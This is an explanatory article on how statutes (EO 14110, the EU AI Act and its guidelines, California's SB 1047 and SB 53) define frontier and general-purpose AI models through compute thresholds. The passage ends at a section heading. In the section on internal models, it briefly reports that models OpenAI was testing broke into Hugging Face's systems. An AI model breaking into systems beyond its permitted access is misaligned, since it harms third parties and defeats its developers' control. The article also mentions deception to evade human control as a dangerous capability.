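# Legal definitions of frontier and general-purpose AI models: how statutes fixed loosely used terms

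## Which terms were loose, and what does it mean for a law to settle them?

Frontier AI, foundation model and general-purpose AI are overlapping names for artificial intelligence models that can perform many different kinds of task, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. A model is the trained program itself, not the products that companies build on it. Researchers, companies and officials used the three names without agreeing on their limits until legislators began to attach duties to them, such as assessing a model's risks or reporting serious incidents. To establish who had these duties, each law had to state which models it covered. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "general-purpose AI model". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, define "frontier model". An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024,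 had its own definition. All four texts depend to some degree on how much computation a developer uses to train a model.

### The vocabulary in 2023

In 2021, researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data at scale and can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks, meaning uses for which it was not specifically trained. One of their examples was GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. Training usually relies on self-supervision, in which the model learns from data without human-added labels, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. The definition did not specify how broad the data or how wide the range of tasks had to be, so each user of the term had to decide.

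Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, found the term so widely used that it could describe any model trained on a subjectively large dataset. They also noted that when a policy document refers to "large" amounts of data without giving a figure, a company bound by the policy can argue that it is exempt.

"Frontier AI" came later and was narrower. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The paper's two dozen contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its examples of dangerous capabilities included enabling a non-expert to design and synthesise a new biological weapon, and evading human control through deception. It left open what should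 count as "sufficiently dangerous".

Two choices in this definition mattered later. First, it excluded narrow models, even very dangerous ones. For example, researchers had set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it had identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted regulation would suit such a system better. Second, the definition covered models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone had found them, because many of the precautions the group proposed apply before a developer knows what a model can do. A regulator therefore needs some way to identify these models. The group suggested looking at models that advance the state of the art and, as an initial way of finding those, at models trained with more than "some very large amount of computational resources".

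If "frontier" means the state of the art, a model can drop out of the frontier without changing, because a competitor has released a better one. But a model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so when it is two years old. Anderljung and colleagues were aware of this difference, and expected that regulators would in time be able to identify training runs likely to produce dangerous capabilities even where the resulting model fell short of the state of the art. Their paper therefore used "frontier" to mean both a leading edge and a level of danger. In 2023 the two meanings covered much the same models, since only the next generation at the leading edge seemed likely to reach that level of danger. The meanings diverge once the leading edge moves past that level, because there are always only a few models at the leading edge, while the number above a fixed level of danger keeps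 growing.

The same group deliberately avoided the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with its use in the EU AI Act, then still a draft, and in other legislation. They described frontier AI as a related but smaller class, with general-purpose functionality and relatively advanced and novel capabilities. Gupta and colleagues instead suggested that "general purpose", which refers to a model's usefulness, might serve regulators better than "foundation" or "frontier", which they regarded as terms of art with shifting and contentious definitions. They compared seven papers and policy documents and found the terms in several combinations. The Stanford paper gave no figure for computation, most of the American texts gave 10^26 operations, and the EU's gave 10^25.

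Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their definition lacks the precision that regulation requires, and say that it is not their role to determine exactly what should fall within its scope. In an appendix, they list what a regulatory definition would need and find none of the possible approaches fully satisfying. As the body of the paper shows, the task is hard because dangerous capabilities are the reason to regulate, yet nobody can reliably predict them while a developer is still deciding whether to train a model, which is when some of the duties would have to begin.

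### Interpretive flexibility and closure

Sociologists of technology have studied disputes of this sort. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) used the history of the bicycle to argue that different social groups can attach different meanings to the same object, which they called interpretive flexibility, and that these meanings led to different designs. Young athletic men saw the high-wheeled penny-farthing as fast and daring, and makers who shared that view built it with ever larger front wheels. Women and older men saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars when it hit a stone, so makers lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back for them.

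Closure is the process by which one meaning prevails and the dispute over it ends. Pinch and Bijker described two ways this can happen. In one, rhetorical closure, someone persuades the relevant groups that the problem no longer exists, whether or not it does. An advertisement for the "Facile" bicycle promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers at the time knew that its height and the rider's forward position made it risky.

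The air-filled tyre illustrates the other mechanism, redefinition of the problem. Dunlop and the tyre's other backers offered it as a cure for vibration. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public found it ugly, and the sporting cyclists on their high-wheelers did not regard vibration as a problem. When air tyres were first fitted to a racing bicycle, spectators laughed until it outpaced every rival. Soon no serious racer would compete on anything else. The cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as a way to go as fast as possible, without changing their minds about vibration.

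Officials could conceivably make a similar substitution for AI models. Those who cannot agree on which models are dangerous may still agree on which took the most computation to train. If that becomes the accepted question, the original disagreement no longer delays the law, even though no one has resolved it.

The sociologists Pinch and Bijker treated stabilisation as a matter of degree, which they roughly measured by the number of definitions, specifications and explanations people attach to a term when they use it. By that measure, "steel" is a stable term today and "frontier AI" in 2023 was not, since careful writers had to explain what they meant each time. But as Pinch and Bijker pointed out, the amount of explanation also depends on the setting. Patents include more of it than handbooks, and statutes spell out nearly everything, so a long definition in a law is poor evidence that people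 outside the law still disagree about the term.

Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, raised the more basic objection that the theory implicitly treats all groups as equals and assumes that every relevant group takes part, when some groups have far more power than others and some are excluded. They argued that it also describes closure as consensus without explaining how the consensus forms or why one group's meaning prevails. This objection applies especially to legislation. A parliament can bind people to a definition they never accepted, and a company may comply with it to the letter while its own researchers still think it is wrong. Settling who must comply is therefore a smaller achievement than settling what a word means.

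Closure may also be temporary, meaning the settlement holds well enough for people to build on, but a change of circumstances can later undo it.

### How "steel" acquired a definition

In a chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992), the historian Thomas Misa examined a dispute over the definition of steel in which money was at stake. American metallurgists had long distinguished iron from steel by carbon content. Wrought iron contained essentially no carbon, steel between 0.2 and 1.0 percent, and cast iron 2 percent or more. Steel, unlike wrought iron, hardened when cooled suddenly. In the 1860s and 1870s, the Bessemer process, which blows air through molten crude iron, produced metal that did not fit this classification. The process melted the metal completely and so freed it of slag, but much of the metal had too little carbon to count as steel under the old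 definition.

Alexander Holley, the engineer who designed nearly all of the first American Bessemer plants, proposed that any malleable metal cast from a fully fluid state be called steel, whatever its carbon content. Henry Howe, a young metallurgist, defended the carbon test and compared the new usage to that of a jeweller who sells brass as gold. Both definitions had technical merit, since some users cared about hardening and others about freedom from slag. They also had commercial consequences. In 1875 steel rails sold for 69 dollars a ton and iron rails for 48. Under Holley's test, every product of the high-temperature furnaces became steel, while three established products of the low-temperature works, blister, puddled and shear steel, became iron.

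The two camps divided accordingly, and no high-temperature steelmaker spoke for the carbon test. John Pearse might have seemed a likely ally for Holley because he had managed a Bessemer works until June 1874. But by October 1875 he had left the firm for a post with a state geological survey and was attacking Holley.

In May 1878, after eighteen months of lobbying by the machine-tool magnate William Sellers and others, the Secretary of the Treasury reclassified an imported fused metal as steel, which carried a higher duty than iron, its previous classification. The ruling favoured Holley's side, but Misa did not find that it or any other official act ended the argument. The economy recovered, the price gap between iron and steel rails nearly vanished, and the railroads, which bought most of the steel, wanted rails of fused metal because they were less likely to crack. By about 1880 the public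 debate was over. No technical commission or professional body had set an authoritative definition, and Misa credits the term's stability to the daily practice of thousands of steelworkers and managers.

Textbooks were much slower to change. In Misa's sample of 27 English-language textbooks, all those published before 1880 used the carbon test. Those from the next two decades were evenly split, and between 1900 and 1909 only 60 percent used the fusion test, while 27 percent still used the carbon test. The financial panic of 1893 also briefly reopened the controversy.

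This is a single case, about a commodity with a few very powerful buyers, so it does not establish a general rule. But it shows that choosing between two defensible definitions can decide which firms get to sell under a name, and that an official ruling for one purpose, here customs duties, can leave a wider dispute unresolved. The incentives differ in AI. Steelmakers fought to be included in the definition because the name raised their prices. An AI developer may want the name "frontier" in its advertising but prefer to avoid it in a statute, where it brings legal obligations.

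### Shared words without agreement

Star and Griesemer (1989) concluded in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* that people can cooperate without consensus, which challenges the assumption behind closure that they need to agree. Their case was the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley from 1907 to 1939, where professional biologists depended on amateur collectors, a wealthy patron, university administrators and hired field hands. These people wanted different things from a bird specimen or a map of California, but they still worked together successfully.

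Part of their explanation was the boundary object, a thing or idea that is loosely defined when several groups share it and precisely defined when each uses it in its own work. A species name can mean a trophy to an amateur and a data point on evolution to a zoologist, yet both can recognise that they mean the same animal. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, added strict written methods for collecting and recording specimens so that the scientists could use what the amateurs brought in. These methods gave precision where it was needed without requiring everyone to adopt the scientists' purposes.

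The concept of a boundary object is easy to apply too broadly. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star (2010) observed that later users had concentrated on interpretive flexibility and had often confused it with the movement back and forth between a loose common use and a well-structured local one. The many different meanings people gave "frontier AI" in 2023 are therefore not enough to make it a boundary object. We would also need to find people moving between the loose term and a strict version of it, as a company lawyer does when counting operations for a compliance file and later talking loosely about "frontier labs".

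There are two rival hypotheses about how the AI statutes affect loosely used terms. According to the closure hypothesis, a statutory definition ends the dispute over a term: researchers, journalists and officials elsewhere adopt the statute's meaning, and the need to explain the term fades. According to the local-meaning hypothesis, a statute adds one precise meaning for one purpose while people continue to use the term loosely elsewhere, and two jurisdictions can define the same term precisely but differently. Legal form favors the local-meaning hypothesis, since statutory definitions usually apply only for the purposes of their own act. But this limits only their legal scope, and statutory meanings do sometimes spread into general speech.

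The evidence needs careful reading because a legislature that copies a number from another may have been persuaded by it, or may only have wanted to spare companies a second calculation. A definition that everyone accepts for three years, until models or politics change, fits temporary closure better than either hypothesis in its pure form.

### Rules, standards and Executive Order 14110

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the content of an obligation in advance, from standards, which leave someone to judge it case by case. A speed limit is a rule, and an instruction to drive safely is a standard. Under a speed limit, drivers know beforehand what is allowed and police need only a measuring device, but the limit also prohibits harmless speeding on an empty road and allows reckless driving at the legal speed in fog. The 2023 definition of frontier AI was a standard because it relied on the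 phrase "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", whereas a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training computation above which a legal category or presumption applies, is a rule.

The first prominent American attempt to regulate such models used both. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which introduced another term, "dual-use foundation model". Its definition, like the Stanford one, required broad data and wide applicability. It also required at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and high performance, actual or easily attainable, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Because most of these criteria call for judgement, the order directed the Department of Commerce to set and update technical conditions for reporting. In the meantime, it required companies to report to the government on any model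 trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

The lower figure reflects differences between fields in how much computation is cause for concern. A biological model may be worrying at a size that would be unremarkable in a chatbot, so a single threshold for all models would have either missed such biological models or covered a great many unremarkable chatbots.

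Gupta and colleagues called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary. They pointed out in 2024 that some of the largest existing models were already capable enough for harmful uses, but that by the available estimates none of them reached the threshold. A more charitable reading is that the drafters meant to catch the next generation of models, which Anderljung and colleagues had advised regulators to treat as possibly dangerous. Even if the drafters intended the category to be empty in the first year, as that reading implies, the order did not cover the models that people were using.

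President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, which ended the duty to report. The order therefore settled the term only briefly, though state legislation later reused its figure of 10^26.

### What the thresholds count

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying 3.5 by 7.1. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The thresholds apply to this total, so a slow cluster that runs for a year and a fast one that runs for a month can reach the same figure. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations *per second* and measures a machine's speed.

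Training happens in stages, so it is not obvious which operations belong in the total. After the long initial run on broad data, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples to adapt it to a task or a style of behaviour. Another company may fine-tune it again later. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, so that the smaller model acquires similar capabilities. Training the smaller model may take modest computation even though its abilities derive from a run that took an enormous amount. A statute that relies on training compute therefore has to specify which of these stages count, as well as set a number.

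For the main training run there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The estimate assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. It leaves out fine-tuning and earlier experiments and abandoned runs.

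Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that the company Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both of the quantities needed. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Outsiders have to guess at the inputs for many commercial models. Gupta and colleagues note that most well-known commercial developers do not disclose their figures, and collected third-party estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Such estimates may be good enough to show that a model is far from a threshold, but they are much less useful when it is close.

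Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the 10^26 that would have triggered a report under the US executive order, which was still in force when Meta released the model. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its upper category once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. By the same formula, Llama 3.1 405B passed that mark after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training.

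## How does the EU AI Act define general-purpose models and systemic risk?

The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers and places duties on each model's provider. The provider is the company or other body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers in both tiers must document the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models in the upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Releasing a model as open source can exempt a provider from some documentation duties, but only in the lower tier.

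### How the category entered the law

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 without any category for general-purpose AI. Most duties in the proposal depended on the purpose for which a company sold a system, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, so a language model with no particular purpose had no obvious place in it.

In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, added a definition of "general purpose AI system" to its version of the Act. The term meant a system that the provider intended for generally applicable functions, such as recognising speech or translating, and that people could use in many contexts. In June 2023, the European Parliament instead defined a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide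 range of tasks, which is close to the Stanford definition of 2021. Parliament wanted duties for every foundation model, whatever its size.

The negotiations stalled in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that developers commit themselves to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. France and Germany were also home to Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the most powerful models to self-regulation.

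The compromise of December 2023 imposed light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on a small upper tier, which models usually enter at 10^25 operations. The three governments did not get self-regulation alone, but the compromise kept codes of practice as one way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The final term combined the two earlier ones, taking "general-purpose" from the Council and, like Parliament's term, applying to a model rather than a finished system.

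### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider markets it. The definition also requires that the model can be built into a variety of other systems. It mentions training on a large amount of data with self-supervision only as an example, so a model trained another way can still qualify. The EU definition depends on what the finished model can do, whereas the Stanford researchers' definition began with the training data.

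Article 3(63) is a standard, in the sense introduced earlier, because it does not specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must perform them. Recital 98 comes closer to a rule. Under it, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, should count as general. But recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, create no duties themselves, although courts use them to interpret the articles. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that Article 3(63) gives companies no specific criteria for checking whether their own models meet the definition.

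### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

The Act's upper tier, general-purpose models with systemic risk, depends on two definitions. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

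Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier" to mean both a leading edge and a level of danger. Article 3(64) refers only to the leading edge. The Commission reads it the same way and expects the qualifying level of capability to rise over time. Article 3(65) adds danger, but only danger from the leading models. Read literally, these definitions imply that a model that could help someone build a weapon would stop presenting a systemic risk once its rivals had moved far enough ahead.

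The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The Act includes a separate power to designate such models as posing systemic risk.

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, capabilities are measured using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", which is another open-ended standard. Article 51(2) adds a numerical rule, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities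 when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

When the negotiators settled on that figure, it roughly matched the most advanced models. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at about twice that amount. The threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it, but the most advanced models keep improving, so a growing share of the models above the threshold will not meet the definition it is supposed to represent.

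A model trained with less than 10^25 operations also belongs in the upper tier as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. However, the Commission reads the Act as requiring providers to notify it in only two cases, at least until it specifies further indicators: when a model reaches the compute threshold, and when a company makes a large enough modification to a model already in the upper tier. The provider of a model below the threshold could therefore have all the duties of the upper tier without having to notify the Commission.

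### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Training runs of this size need months of planning and a large advance allocation of computing capacity, so the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. A developer planning to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B would have to notify within two weeks of making its estimate and could not wait until the run passed the threshold. In the notification, the provider must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the figure. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must still monitor the compute it actually uses.

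Under Article 52(2), the provider may submit arguments with its notification to show that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk although it meets the condition. The European Commission puts the burden of evidence on the provider and asks for achieved or forecast benchmark results. It also advises providers to include anything else relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture and the tools it will use. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold when judging whether it is among the most advanced. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 operations should therefore have an easier case than one at ten times that amount.

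A provider cannot remove a model from the systemic-risk tier by pointing to safeguards it has installed or plans to install, because in the Commission's view such a model still poses systemic risks that need continued assessment. This is sensible, since otherwise a company could use its safety measures to escape the duty to maintain them. It also means the exception depends almost entirely on whether the model is as capable as its compute suggests.

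Filing arguments does not suspend the upper tier's requirements. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider has been subject to those requirements since the model first met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the requirements end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the same model later.

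The Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk without the model meeting any threshold. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientific experts, and it applies the criteria in Annex XIII. The list on Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page, a law firm's copy of the text, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute. The annex as adopted in 2024 also covers the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, its reach and its number of registered end users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Apart from that figure, the Commission weighs the criteria without a set formula, so designation as a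 whole is a standard rather than a fixed rule. Designation is also the part of the Act that comes closest to regulating a model for what it does in the world, since a widely used model of moderate size could qualify.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate its model, and the provider may face a fine. The provider's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission instead designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria, the duties start only on the day the provider learns of the decision.

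Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can ask for reassessment six months after a designation on those criteria, if it has detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. Article 52 contains no such procedure for a model that was classified through the compute presumption and has since fallen behind newer models. Its provider could present arguments only with the notification, when the model was probably at its most advanced relative to others. The relative definition in Article 3(64) suggests that models should leave the upper tier as they age, but the procedure tends to keep them in. That may be the better result for a model whose dangers do not diminish with age. The Commission must also publish and update a list of upper-tier models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

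### The guidelines of July 2025 and the 10^23 test

The Act set a numerical threshold for models with systemic risk but not for general-purpose models as a whole. A company that had trained a modest language model could read the definition in Article 3(63) and still not know whether the Act covered the model. The Commission published guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply, mainly to answer such questions.

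The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines. A provider that reads the definition differently must therefore be prepared to defend that reading, in court if necessary. The Commission also promises to assess each case on its facts, and it may amend or withdraw the guidelines. It has excluded their use for other EU laws, including laws on liability, so its reading of the term applies only to the AI Act, as the local-meaning hypothesis would predict.

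The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. It included language because a model that can generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason. It included image and video generators because they can produce a wide range of content, although it acknowledged that they usually perform a narrower range of tasks.

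The Commission's consultation draft of spring 2025 proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (2025). Officials had based that figure partly on models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. They later decided that these models were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover, removed them from the sample and raised the threshold tenfold. Even so, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

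The Commission chose compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one figure that a company can estimate fairly easily. It presents 10^23 as the compute typically used for a model with a billion parameters, which links the test to recital 98. The link is loose. By the formula in the previous section, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10^23 only after about 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for a model 405 times as large. The Commission's own sample of eight unnamed models also shows the two measures coming apart:

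| Model in the Commission's sample | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | A billion parameters or more? | Above 10^23 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |

Model A has nearly four times as many parameters as recital 98 requires, and its 3.3 trillion training tokens are a large amount of data by most accounts, yet it falls below the compute threshold. Model C meets the threshold with little more than half as many parameters as Model A. The Commission admits that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, and parameter count is also imperfect.

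For this reason the test is only indicative. A model that passes is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and the Act still covers a general-purpose model that fails. The Commission gives several examples of narrow models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model that only transcribes speech passes the test because it generates text, but the Act does not cover it. The same is true of models that only read text aloud or compose songs from written prompts. A chess program or a weather model fails the output part of the test and is also too narrow to qualify.

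In one of these examples, the Commission treats a program that sharpens low-resolution images as passing the output part of the test, although the wording asks for text-to-image generation and the program starts from an image. This does not affect the result, because the program is too narrow to count as a general-purpose model anyway, but it suggests that officials will read the test with some freedom.

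The definition in Article 3(63) can override the 10^23 test in either direction. The 10^25 presumption is firmer because it is part of the law itself and a provider can displace it only by persuading the Commission. In practice, most companies can use the lower figure to see which way they will have to argue, if they have to argue at all.

### Which computation counts

Under the guidelines, the same training run can have two compute totals. For a model outside the upper tier, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating its parameters. To determine whether a model belongs in the upper tier, they count cumulative compute, which in principle includes everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. Recital 111 names pre-training (the long first run on broad data), synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training material, such as worked solutions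 to mathematics problems) and fine-tuning. The Commission declined to draw up a complete list because methods change quickly, but it did specify how to treat a number of cases.

| Computation spent on | Must it go into the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
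| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluating the model, or attacking it to find weaknesses | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments from which only people learn | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

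If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100, since it needed them all to choose the ten. The rule for distillation is more lenient. When a developer uses a large model to generate private training data for a small one, it counts the computation used to generate the data but not the far larger amount used to train the large model.

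Providers may work from the architecture, using the formula of six operations per parameter per token, or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. One image generator in the Commission's sample took 200,000 chip-hours. At an assumed peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and half of that in practice, the total comes to

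200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

which the Commission rounds to 10^23, the threshold itself.

A provider may estimate training compute by any method it believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25.

The total can also keep growing after release, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of one model's life. An update adds to the existing total and does not create a new model. Providers therefore do not have to start their paperwork again with each version, and they cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one long training effort into several short ones.

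### When a modifier becomes a provider

When a company further trains another company's model, the Commission considers it the provider of the modified version if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as the indicator, so the company becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Thousands of businesses adapt other companies' models, and treating each as a provider would multiply the paperwork for little benefit.

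For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. To reach that, a company would have to train the model on more than 5.2 trillion additional tokens, and few businesses that adapt a chatbot for their customers would use nearly that many. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the test and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

A modifier that does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, for an upper-tier model and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. If Meta had kept its figures secret and they had been impossible to estimate, the limit for modifying its model would have fallen to roughly 1.4 trillion tokens. A company that modifies a model trained far above the threshold therefore benefits from finding out the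 model's actual training compute.

In the lower tier, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it can add information about the new training data to the existing documents. In the upper tier, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of risk assessment, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a change would alter the risks.

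### Does the Act cover a model that no one releases?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. Prompted by the incident, Andrš (2026) asks in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* whether the Act covers models used only internally, and argues that companies cannot assume it doesn't. She considers the question especially important because developers increasingly use their own models to help build the next ones.

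The articles of the Act seem to exclude, on two grounds, a model that a Californian company trains and runs only for its own researchers. Article 2(1)(a), which appears unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose AI models in the Union. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. Article 3(63) also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release.

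Recital 97 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) suggests that the Act can cover models a company uses only internally. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This exemption would be unnecessary if internal use always fell outside the Act. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of their potentially significant negative effects. However, it also repeats that the definition should not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

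The Commission's guidelines draw the converse of this exemption. They list purely internal use as an example of placing a model on the market if that use is essential to serving the company's customers or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that runs its lending decisions on a model it trained itself would probably meet this test. It is less clear whether an AI company would if its internal model writes much of the code for its next commercial model. That work is arguably essential to a product, but it could also count as research and development, which Article 3(63) excludes. The guidelines are not binding, and a court might find that the example stretches the word "supply" too far, since the company supplies the model only to itself.

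The uncertainty is greatest for models that a company never intends to sell. If a company plans to release a model in the EU, the duty to notify can arise before training begins, and the Commission counts the model's life from the start of pre-training, so the Act can apply months before any customer uses the model. For a purely internal model, Andrš is right to warn that companies should not take exemption for granted. But the wording of Articles 2 and 3 gives a company that claims exemption a serious argument, and only the Court of Justice can decide between the two readings.

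### The amendments of 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its main purpose was to simplify the Act and postpone many of the duties for high-risk systems, a separate category that depends on use. In Article 3, legislators rewrote the definition of a "safety component" and added definitions of small and medium-sized companies, but did not change points 63 to 65. The official texts of Articles 51 and 52 as of 27 July 2026 are also unchanged, so the 10^25 presumption and its procedure remain as adopted in 2024.

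The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has since published answers to frequently asked questions. CADE's undated summary, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, says the answers explain how the Office interprets the definitions, the compute thresholds and the position of those who modify models. It reports no change to any of them.

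The amendments added a consequence to the lower-tier definition, that of a general-purpose model. The AI Office already supervised AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider had developed both. The legislators extended this supervision, with some exceptions, to systems developed by a different company in the same corporate group. Whether a model counts as general-purpose can now determine whether the Commission or a national authority supervises the products that other companies in the group build on it.

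## How did California's definition change between SB 1047 and SB 53?

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on the most powerful AI models. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Both bills set their main threshold at more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They differed in their other conditions for covering a model or company, and in how much they required of developers.

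In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed what SB 1047 would have required. Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have had to hire outside auditors. Because these duties were heavy, developers had good reason to care about the limits of "covered model", the bill's term for the models it regulated.

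### SB 1047: from expected performance to cost

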